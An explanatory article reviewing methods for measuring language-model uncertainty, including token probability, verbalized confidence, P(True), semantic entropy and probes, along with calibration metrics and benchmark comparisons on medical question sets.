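# Comparing methods for measuring language model uncertainty in medicine and other expert fields

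## How is a language model's uncertainty measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it learned from a large body of existing writing. People now ask these models medical, legal, scientific and financial questions, and the answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of research that tries to give each answer a number that tracks how likely it is to be wrong. A hospital or a law firm could use that number to decide which answers a person has to check.

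An uncertainty method is any procedure that produces such a number, and a confidence score is the same number reversed. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two further, applying uncertainty to a question and confidence to a particular answer. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) treats the two words as mostly interchangeable, as does much of the field. The distinction occasionally matters, as in one case below.

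Most of these scores are rules of thumb. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), researchers justify them by showing that they correlate with errors on test questions, but the correlation may not hold for a different model, prompt or subject. So a method that does well on quiz questions needs to be tested again on clinical ones.

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them into black-box methods, which use only the output text, gray-box methods, which use some extra signals such as probabilities, and white-box methods, which use the model's internal workings. Access limits the choice of method in practice because many mainstream models are available only through restricted interfaces that hide those extra signals (Wang and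 Zhang, 2026). Wang and Zhang's *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compared 24 black-box methods on four models and four dataset settings and found that no single method performed best throughout.

### Token probability

The small pieces of text are tokens, often three or four characters long. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token it could write next, and the simplest confidence score uses the probabilities of the tokens it did write. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product

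P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | s₁, x) · P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) · …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Products shrink with length, so an answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, scores only 0.36, the same as a one-token answer with probability 0.36. Researchers therefore often use length normalization, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and converts the result back to a probability. This gives 0.88 for the three-token answer and 0.95 for the twenty-token one. Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by this number, or about 1.14 for the three-token answer. A stricter variant uses only the probability of the least likely token. Length normalization often helps in practice, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) concede in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*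 that it has little theoretical justification.

This method requires nothing beyond generating the answer, provided the model's owner exposes the probabilities. It is also simple to apply to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter with a single probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the largest Anthropic model it studied, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

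Uncertainty is harder to measure in free text because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A low probability may therefore reflect only uncertainty about how to phrase the answer.

Later training can distort the probabilities too. Developers usually tune a chat model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration became much worse after this step, although flattening the distribution by the same amount everywhere largely repaired it on three sets of questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that the chat version of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, was also less well calibrated than the base version.

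### Verbalized confidence and P(True)

That damage was one reason to try asking the model directly how sure it is. In this method, called verbalized confidence, the prompt requests a percentage or a phrase from a fixed scale running from "very low" to "very high". Researchers convert the phrases to evenly spaced numbers, which on a five-step scale would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The request can come in the same prompt as the question or in a second prompt after the answer, and *Just Ask for Calibration* found that the two versions sometimes differ drastically in calibration. It also found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities on several closed models from 2023, but results on the Llama chat model were mixed.

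Verbalized confidence works with any model that returns text, and it requires only a few extra words or one short follow-up. It is also the score ordinary users are most likely to see. But the model generates this score as text, the same way it generates the answer, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches how often the model is right.

P(True) sits between the two approaches. Kadavath and colleagues set it out in these steps:

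1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the question together with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. The confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)", whatever it would actually have written.

P(True) needs the probability of one token, and its basic form runs the model twice. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. Adding twenty solved examples to the prompt helped, as did listing other answers the same model had given to the question, which let it compare the proposed answer with alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues used both additions in their comparison, so their version needs much more computation than the original, as well as some questions with known answers. Readers who see P(True) in a results table therefore have to check which version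 the researchers ran. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), for example, compares P(True) with confidence that the model states as a percentage or on a verbal scale.

### Sample consistency and semantic entropy

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Answers can vary because models normally pick tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Near zero, the model almost always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified distribution. Sample consistency is the share of repeated answers that agree. Measuring it requires only the model's text output, so it works on closed models, but ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one answer.

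Farquhar and colleagues asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein, but under identical instructions the model sometimes gave that answer and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten sampled answers were G12C, two were G12D and one was a third variant, G12V, agreement on the most common answer would be 7/10 = 0.7.

Votes are easy to count when the answers are letters or short names, but sentences must first be grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy is a formal way of doing this, and the version by Farquhar and colleagues has three stages.

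1. Sample several answers to the question; they used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread.

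The formula is

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. A discrete variant does without token probabilities and sets P(c | x) to the share of samples that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

For the sotorasib example the discrete version gives

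SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 when all agree to ln 10, about 2.30, when all differ. Entropy depends on how the less common answers are split, as well as on the share of the most common one. A 7–3 split and a 7–1–1–1 split both have an agreement of 0.7, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94.

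The entropy of 0.80 measures the model's uncertainty about the question, so it is the same whichever answer the user sees. Confidence depends on the answer, and if the user sees G12V, the confidence measured by agreement is only 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues treated a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and used the entropy of the ten samples to predict whether that answer was right.

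Multiple-choice answers need no grouping by meaning, since two answers match when their letters match. Discrete semantic entropy then becomes plain entropy over the votes, and its only remaining advantage over simple agreement is its sensitivity to minority answers. The extra computation is worthwhile on free text, but mistakes in grouping can distort the entropy. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The grouping step separated them, so the entropy was high although the answers did not conflict.

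A more serious limit of every method based on repetition is that it can't detect an error the model makes consistently. Suppose the model had answered G12D ten times out of ten. Agreement would be 1.0 and entropy would be 0, the best possible values, but the answer would still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets confabulations, which are errors that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, and that it does not help with errors a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently. In medicine, such a confidently wrong answer is the worst case, because the score that should prompt a second look suggests instead that the answer is reliable.

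### Probes

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. To build one, researchers run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, label each question, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model.

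Probes are commonly trained on one of two kinds of label. An accuracy probe learns from whether the model's answer was right, so it needs questions with known answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead label each training question by whether its semantic entropy was high or low. This requires ten samples per question during training but no answer key. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation, whereas sampling takes five to ten times the normal amount. In their tests on open models including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, these probes transferred to new sets of questions better than accuracy probes did, but did not perform as well as the sampling methods they approximate.

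Trained methods tend to work less well on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Kadavath and colleagues built an earlier method called P(IK), short for "I know", by retraining the whole model, with an added output, to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. (Liu and colleagues treat P(IK) and P(True) as the same method, but only P(True) evaluates a particular answer.) After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter version separated trivia questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was only 0.62 on grade-school mathematics and 0.61 on completing the last word of a passage. Probes also require access to a model's hidden states, so in practice they can be used only on open models or by the companies that own closed ones.

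The table compares the methods. The computing requirements it lists are from *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, except those for P(True), which are from Liu and colleagues and from Kadavath and colleagues, and those for probes, which are from Kossen and colleagues.

| Method | Needed from the model | Added cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None |
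| Verbalized confidence | Text | A few words, or one follow-up prompt |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One follow-up prompt; several more answers in the stronger version |
| Sample consistency | Text | One full answer per sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text (discrete version) or token probabilities | One full answer per sample, plus the grouping |
| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none once trained |

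### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the score, read as a probability, matches the share of answers that are right. A score can do well on one and poorly on the other, so studies that report only one are easy to misread.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher score in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the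 scores, so it works for entropies, which do not run from 0 to 1, as well as for percentages. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, using free-text answers from open models of 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, which means that a wrong answer was rated more certain than a correct one in roughly one in five pairs.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a proportion p of the predictions made with that confidence is correct. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence in each and six are right, its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

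Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. The researcher sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the share of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. The ten answers stated at 90% all fall in one bin, and the ECE is 0.3. If we add ten answers stated at 60%, of which six are right, the second bin has no gap. The ECE then falls to 0.15, although the first ten answers are as overconfident as before. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which stays at 0.3 in this example. They use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, and this choice can change the result.

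The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for the first ten answers is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33, where lower is better. The model would have scored better by expressing complete uncertainty, since stating 50% every time gives 0.25. Stating 60% every time would have given 0.24. Both discrimination and calibration affect the score.

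Scoring ten hypothetical answers, five right and five wrong, in two ways shows how much the two properties can differ.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE (ten equal-width bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for each right answer, 0.95 for each wrong one | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 for every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The scores in the first row discriminate perfectly, so a cut-off at 0.97 would catch every error. But every answer scored 0.95 is wrong, and a doctor who read that score as "95% likely to be right" would be misled. The scores in the second row are perfectly calibrated and have the better Brier score, but they are useless for deciding which answers to check.

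Unrealistic probabilities are easier to fix than scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A researcher with a set of answers already marked right or wrong can fit a curve that converts raw scores into realistic probabilities. Guo and colleagues found that a curve with a single adjustable number was often enough for the image and text classifiers they tested. The AUROC does not change as long as the conversion keeps the scores in order. No such conversion can fix the second row, where the scores have no useful order. The method also assumes that the marked answers resemble the new ones, and a hospital may have no marked answers for its own patients.

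Researchers commonly use uncertainty scores in two ways. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to produce a set of possible answers for each new case. The set contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, provided that the new cases resemble the earlier ones.

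### The question sets

Most comparisons use a few public question sets. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and most studies use its English part, which comes from the exam that doctors in the United States must pass. MedMCQA is a much larger set of four-option questions from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research papers, which a model usually answers after reading the paper's abstract. BioASQ comes from an annual challenge in the life sciences and includes questions that need free-text answers. GPQA contains multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard even for educated people with a search engine. Unlike these specialist sets, TriviaQA contains general trivia questions with short free-text answers.

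The question formats affect the scores as much as the subjects do. Ten samples on a four-option question can spread over four letters at most, which caps the entropy at ln 4, or 1.39. On free text all ten answers can differ, so the cap is ln 10, or 2.30. Random guessing is right a quarter of the time with four options and almost never on free text. Free-text answers also have to be marked, whether by people, a second language model or simple word overlap. Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of marking method can profoundly affect an experiment's conclusion.

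## Do methods that win on general questions also win on medical ones?

Researchers developed most uncertainty methods on trivia and general-knowledge questions. *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (Wu, Yu and Zhou, July 2024) reported that these methods did poorly on three medical question sets when tested with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. A month earlier, Farquhar and colleagues had reported an average of 0.790 for the same method.

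The two tests also differed in question format and number of samples, so we can't tell from the figure of 0.53 how much of the drop came from medicine. Farquhar and colleagues tested both of those Llama models, and one of their five question sets was BioASQ, from the life sciences. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes they tried. But their questions called for free-text answers, and they drew ten samples for each, whereas Wu, Yu and Zhou used closed-format questions and five samples. Five votes on a four-option question can split in only six ways, from unanimous to 2–1–1–1, while ten free-text answers can split in 42. With fewer possible scores, right and wrong answers tie more often.

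### Two-phase Verification

Wu, Yu and Zhou proposed an alternative that needs no token probabilities. It tests whether a model's explanation of its answer agrees with the same model's output when that explanation is withheld.

1. The model answers the question and explains the answer step by step.
2. It writes verification questions that check the factual claims in the explanation.
3. It answers the verification questions independently, without the explanation.
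4. It answers them again, this time referring to the explanation.
5. Conflicts between the two sets of answers raise the uncertainty score.

Suppose a model recommends a drug and explains that the drug is safe for people with kidney disease. A verification question might ask whether the drug is safe for those patients. If the model answers "no" without the explanation and "yes" with it, it probably made the claim to support its recommendation, and the recommendation deserves less trust.

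Two-phase Verification had the best overall result in the paper, with an average AUROC of 0.586. That is still weak, since the method would rate a wrong answer as more certain than a right one in about 41 of every 100 pairs.

Wu, Yu and Zhou also concluded that larger models tend to give more reliable uncertainty estimates. Their table gives little support for this, because most of the entropy-based methods did worse on the 13-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion one. Two sizes of one model family are also too few to establish a trend. Farquhar and colleagues found semantic entropy about equally good from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and only P(True) seemed to improve with size. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a later study of clinical exam questions, found that larger models tended to give better estimates. The trend was clearest for the confidence that models state in their answers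 and weaker for semantic entropy.

Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, tested an adapted version of Two-phase Verification on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The model answered multiple-choice questions in the role of a medical specialist and stated a confidence C between 0 and 1. It then wrote four verification questions and answered each one twice. Martinez compared the paired answers by the words they shared, which is a cruder test than comparing their meaning, and called I the share of pairs that did not match. The final confidence was

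S = C · (1 − I)

so a stated confidence of 0.9 with one mismatch in four became 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The table gives the results for one specialist role before and after this correction.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 100 questions | 52.0% | 0.374 | 0.185 | 0.537 | 0.678 |
| MedQA, 250 questions | 54.4% | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.574 | 0.556 |
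| MedMCQA, 100 questions | 45.0% | 0.469 | 0.323 | 0.501 | 0.437 |
| MedMCQA, 250 questions | 42.8% | 0.469 | 0.271 | 0.536 | 0.503 |

Calibration error fell by between 31% and 51%, but discrimination got worse on three of the four sets. Much of the calibration gain probably comes from lowering every score. On the larger MedQA set, the model's stated confidence had averaged about 90%, while its accuracy was 54%. Verification reduced the average confidence to 42%, which left the model somewhat underconfident. Lowering every score by the same amount would also have reduced the error, without helping to identify the wrong answers.

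The AUROC changes are uncertain too, since the 95% intervals before and after verification overlap on all four sets. The calibration figures for MedMCQA are also questionable, because the starting error of 0.469 lies above the upper end of the interval that Martinez reports for it, on both the smaller and the larger set. Most of the questions in the sets were ones on which four specialist versions of the model had disagreed, so the results may not apply to easier questions.

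Combining all four specialists with verification gave better results, with an AUROC of 0.630 on the larger MedQA set and 0.594 on the larger MedMCQA set. This took about 16 times as many model calls as a single specialist without verification. Martinez did not compare the system with ordinary repeated sampling using the same number of calls, so the extra computation may explain some of the gain.

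### The same test on trivia and medicine

A fairer comparison keeps the models, answer format and scoring the same for general and medical questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) does this with four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. It uses 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general), BioASQ (biomedical) and MedicalQA, a set of exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA rewritten so that the model has to answer without seeing any options.

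They sampled answers as Farquhar and colleagues did, and a second language model marked the low-temperature answer as right or wrong. They also trained a semantic entropy probe and an accuracy probe on 70% of each set and kept 15%, about 150 questions, for the final test. The AUROCs below are averages over the four models, and the token probabilities are length-normalized.

| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
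|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

The averages support the claim that uncertainty methods work less well in medicine, but not the claim that a different method works best there. Semantic entropy scored 0.124 lower on the medical exam questions than on trivia, yet it ranked first on all three sets.

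The drop may have more to do with the difficulty of the questions than with their medical content. On average, the models correctly answered 61% of the TriviaQA questions, 44% of the BioASQ questions and 21% of the MedicalQA questions. When a model's accuracy is low, a larger share of its correct answers are lucky guesses, which look as uncertain as its errors. The study did not include a set of equally hard trivia questions, which would show whether the subject itself matters.

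The change in score from TriviaQA to MedicalQA also varied by model and method. Semantic entropy fell by about 0.20 on Llama and Qwen, but by only 0.05 on Gemma and Ministral. On Gemma, the accuracy probe did as well on the medical exam questions (0.755) as on trivia (0.752). Token probability did better on the medical questions than on trivia for Llama and Gemma, although its trivia score on Gemma was at chance.

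The ranking is also less settled than the averages suggest. The next table gives the MedicalQA results for each model, with the best in bold.

| Model | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | **0.690** | 0.688 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.643 | **0.671** |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.635 | 0.701 | 0.634 | **0.755** |
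| Ministral 8B | 0.551 | **0.772** | 0.539 | 0.569 |

Semantic entropy came first on only one of the four models, Ministral, but its lead there was large enough to give it the best average. Without Ministral, the accuracy probe would be slightly ahead, at 0.689 against 0.679. On BioASQ, semantic entropy came first on every model, though by tiny margins on Qwen and Gemma.

Of these differences on MedicalQA, only the one for Ministral is reliable. The test set has about 150 questions and accuracy is near 20%, so each AUROC is based on roughly 26 to 35 correct answers. Phillips and colleagues report standard deviations of around 0.05 for most of these figures, as large as the biggest gap between first and second place on the other three models. The accuracy probe also had the advantage of training on 700 marked questions of the same kind, which a hospital might not have.

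Phillips and colleagues recommend combining the accuracy probe with an entropy score. This raised AUROC on all three datasets for the methods that take less compute. It helped semantic entropy only on trivia, where the average AUROC over the four models rose from 0.826 to 0.839. The average fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA. The fall on MedicalQA came mainly from Ministral, where the combination scored 0.628 and semantic entropy alone scored 0.772. Phillips and colleagues base their recommendation partly on measures of how well a system can meet a strict limit on errors.

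Other medical studies also ranked semantic entropy first. *Mind the Gap* found it the strongest method overall on clinical exam questions, and it performed well even on the smallest model in that study, Llama 3.2 3B. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how mentions of a patient's religion or sexual orientation affect medical answers, used semantic entropy because two earlier studies, including *Mind the Gap*, found it the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions. The poor 2024 result therefore does not hold for semantic entropy in general. On these small models, it still usually beats the other methods in medicine, but it separates right answers from wrong ones less well than it does on trivia.

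### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary from one sample to the next. When Phillips and colleagues plotted scores for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many questions had an entropy at or near zero, including a large number with wrong answers as well as some with correct ones. Entropy cannot rank these answers. The accuracy probe gave them a range of scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones. On this model and question set, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888, against 0.844 for semantic entropy, and the two together reached 0.910.

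Those were trivia questions, so repeated errors are not limited to medicine. They also depend on the model, since on the same questions semantic entropy beat the probe for Llama and Ministral and tied with it for Gemma.

Farquhar and colleagues had themselves excluded repeated errors from the scope of their method, including those learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases in which training has led a model to mislead its users. But they argued that arbitrary errors are a major part of the problem, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on the model's hidden states, which can also detect other kinds of error. The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.687. Their test may have contained an unusually high share of arbitrary errors, however, because they withheld the background passages that accompany some of the question sets, partly to induce more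 such errors.

Some researchers disagree about what low entropy means. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a different score, argues that semantic entropy captures only the randomness of text generation and misses a model's lack of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say that a lack of knowledge causes the errors their method catches. Both accounts are partly right, because a model that doesn't know a fact may guess differently each time, which produces high entropy, or repeat one plausible guess, which produces none.

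In medicine, a model may keep giving the same answer even when several diagnoses are plausible. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a study of confidence scores in medical consultations, points out that consistency measures how well a model's possible answers agree with each other, not how likely each disease is in the patient. Agreement and likelihood differ more because common diseases take up much more of the training text than rare ones. If a patient's only symptom is a fever, the sampled answers should include flu, a cold and pneumonia, so agreement should be low. A model that has learned to associate fever mostly with flu could answer "flu" every time, and the high agreement would then reflect its training text rather than the patient's condition.

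The same study describes a separate problem with token probability. In one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", the model split the term into five tokens. It was very uncertain about the first, "Ant", but the remaining tokens were almost certain to follow. If the first token had a probability of 0.3 and the other four 0.99 each, the length-normalized probability would be 0.78, which hides most of the uncertainty about the first token. Long medical terms make this problem more likely. The variant that uses only the least likely token would give 0.3.

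In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions meant to provoke repeated errors. The questions contain cues that point to a familiar answer, along with a detail that rules it out. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that often appears in exam questions about brain bleeds, but the patient has no brain and so cannot have a brain bleed. Just over half of the questions include an option to ask for more information. At least two of three physicians had to agree that a medical graduate could reasonably answer each question.

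Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models, all from around the end of 2024, did significantly worse: DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and OpenAI's o1 48%. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times and measured confidence by the agreement among the answers and by their entropy. All four models were overconfident on both measures. Smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were less accurate and even more overconfident. The models' accuracy and Brier scores were much worse on these questions than on 254 ordinary questions about clinical knowledge.

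Kim and colleagues repeated the questions in a way that may have made the models look more certain than they would under normal sampling. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it and, to produce some variation, changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which could leave most answers unchanged. Because the questions were designed to mislead, the results show that strong models can repeat errors, but not how often they do so in practice. The models also did not always fail where people did. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs and eight correctly in no more than four runs.

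*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured how common such errors are on standard medical exam questions, using eight answers to each. It also tested the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and MedXpertQA, a much harder set of expert-level medical questions. The last column is the product of the two before it, which is the share of all questions on which the eight answers were unanimous and wrong.

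| Question set | All eight answers agree | Share of those that are wrong | Unanimous and wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% | 10% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

On MedQA, a unanimous answer was right about 87% of the time, so agreement was a useful but imperfect sign of correctness. On the harder MedXpertQA, a unanimous answer was right only slightly more than 20% of the time. A hospital that set its threshold using MedQA and then used the system on harder cases would accept many high-confidence errors.

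The explanations that accompany unanimous answers contain a little more information than the answer letters. Semantic entropy computed from the explanations separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on MMLU-Pro medicine. The researchers got better results by giving the model evidence against its answer, collecting eight new answers and checking whether the majority had moved to a different option. Combining this test with the earlier signals raised the AUROC among unanimous answers to 0.730.

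The effect of a challenge depended on its content. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without giving it any evidence, changed none of 746 unanimous votes, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones. The effect also varied by model. Counter-evidence overturned 15.4% of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's wrong unanimous answers and 3.7% of its correct ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, it overturned 54.2% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3% of the correct ones.

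## Which method works best on clinical exam questions?

Methods that compare repeated answers did best in both broad comparisons on clinical exam questions. In the first, from spring 2024, researchers tested stated confidence, token probability and sample consistency on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. *Mind the Gap* extended that work to newer models and more question types, and found that the quality of an uncertainty score depends heavily on the model and the medical specialty.

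### The 2024 comparison

The researchers began with 723 patient cases: 418 from MedQA, 200 case reports from a medical journal, and 105 new questions based on difficult hospital cases. They gave the models no answer options, and at least two physicians marked each answer. GPT-4 was right on 69% of the MedQA questions but only 32% of the case reports. Llama 2 was right on 22% of the MedQA questions and 14% of the case reports.

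For stated confidence, the model reread its own answer and rated it from 0 to 100. For token probability, the researchers used either the average or the lowest probability in the answer. For sample consistency, they collected 15 answers to each question and measured agreement in two ways. In one, GPT-4 counted how many answers matched the most common one. In the other, a sentence embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were.

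The table gives the AUROC of the better consistency score for each model.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The researchers report an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 for the embedding version of consistency and 0.66 to 0.74 for the version that uses GPT-4's count. The embedding version's range applies only to diagnosis questions, since neither version exceeded 0.56 on treatment questions with Llama 2. Consistency also came second to stated confidence on diagnosis questions with Llama 3 and to token probability on treatment questions with Llama 2.

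Nearly all the scores worked better on diagnosis questions than on treatment questions. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen more text about diagnosis in training, or that many treatment questions have several partly correct answers but only one that is marked correct. In the second case, a model could switch between reasonable treatments or consistently choose one that is marked wrong, so its consistency would be a poor guide to whether its answer was marked correct.

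The embedding version had the higher AUROC but poor calibration, because its scores bunched between 0.8 and 1.0. A score of 0.85 looks high but is near the bottom of that range. GPT-4's count was much closer to the actual share of correct answers. The researchers therefore recommend embeddings only to users who have marked cases for rescaling the scores. Stated confidence was too high almost everywhere.

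### Ten models and eleven specialties

*Mind the Gap* covers 1,810 four-option questions. Of these, 870 come from MedQA and MedMCQA, with 145 in each of six common specialties, such as cardiology and pediatrics. The other 940 cover five fields that medical question sets usually leave out: biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected these questions for *MedExQA* from free online mock tests and practice exams.

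The ten open models date from 2023 to early 2025. Six are general models from the Llama and Mistral families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps. The last two, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and OpenBioLLM-70B, had extra training on biomedical text.

Each model saw the options but wrote a full answer that began with the letter of its choice. The researchers compared four scores:

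- the average token probability of the answer
- G-NLL, a newer score based on token probabilities
- confidence stated in a second prompt (an appendix says that they left such methods out, but the main results include one)
- semantic entropy over ten sampled answers, grouped by letter

Semantic entropy had the best overall combination of discrimination and calibration. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, for example, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.686 for G-NLL and 0.661 for average token probability.

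The study did not test why semantic entropy performed best, but its design suggests two reasons. Semantic entropy used only the chosen letters, so differences in wording could not affect it. The researchers also shuffled the options before each of the ten answers, so a model that was guessing, or that favoured whichever option came first, would pick different answers across samples and have higher entropy. Shuffling probably made the test more sensitive than repeating an identical prompt would have.

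### Why G-NLL did poorly

G-NLL dates from 2024 and had done well on non-clinical questions. It needs only one answer, which the model produces by choosing the most likely token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the score its G. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, here the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability:

G-NLL(x) = − Σ ln P(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, x)

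A higher total means more uncertainty, and there is no length normalization.

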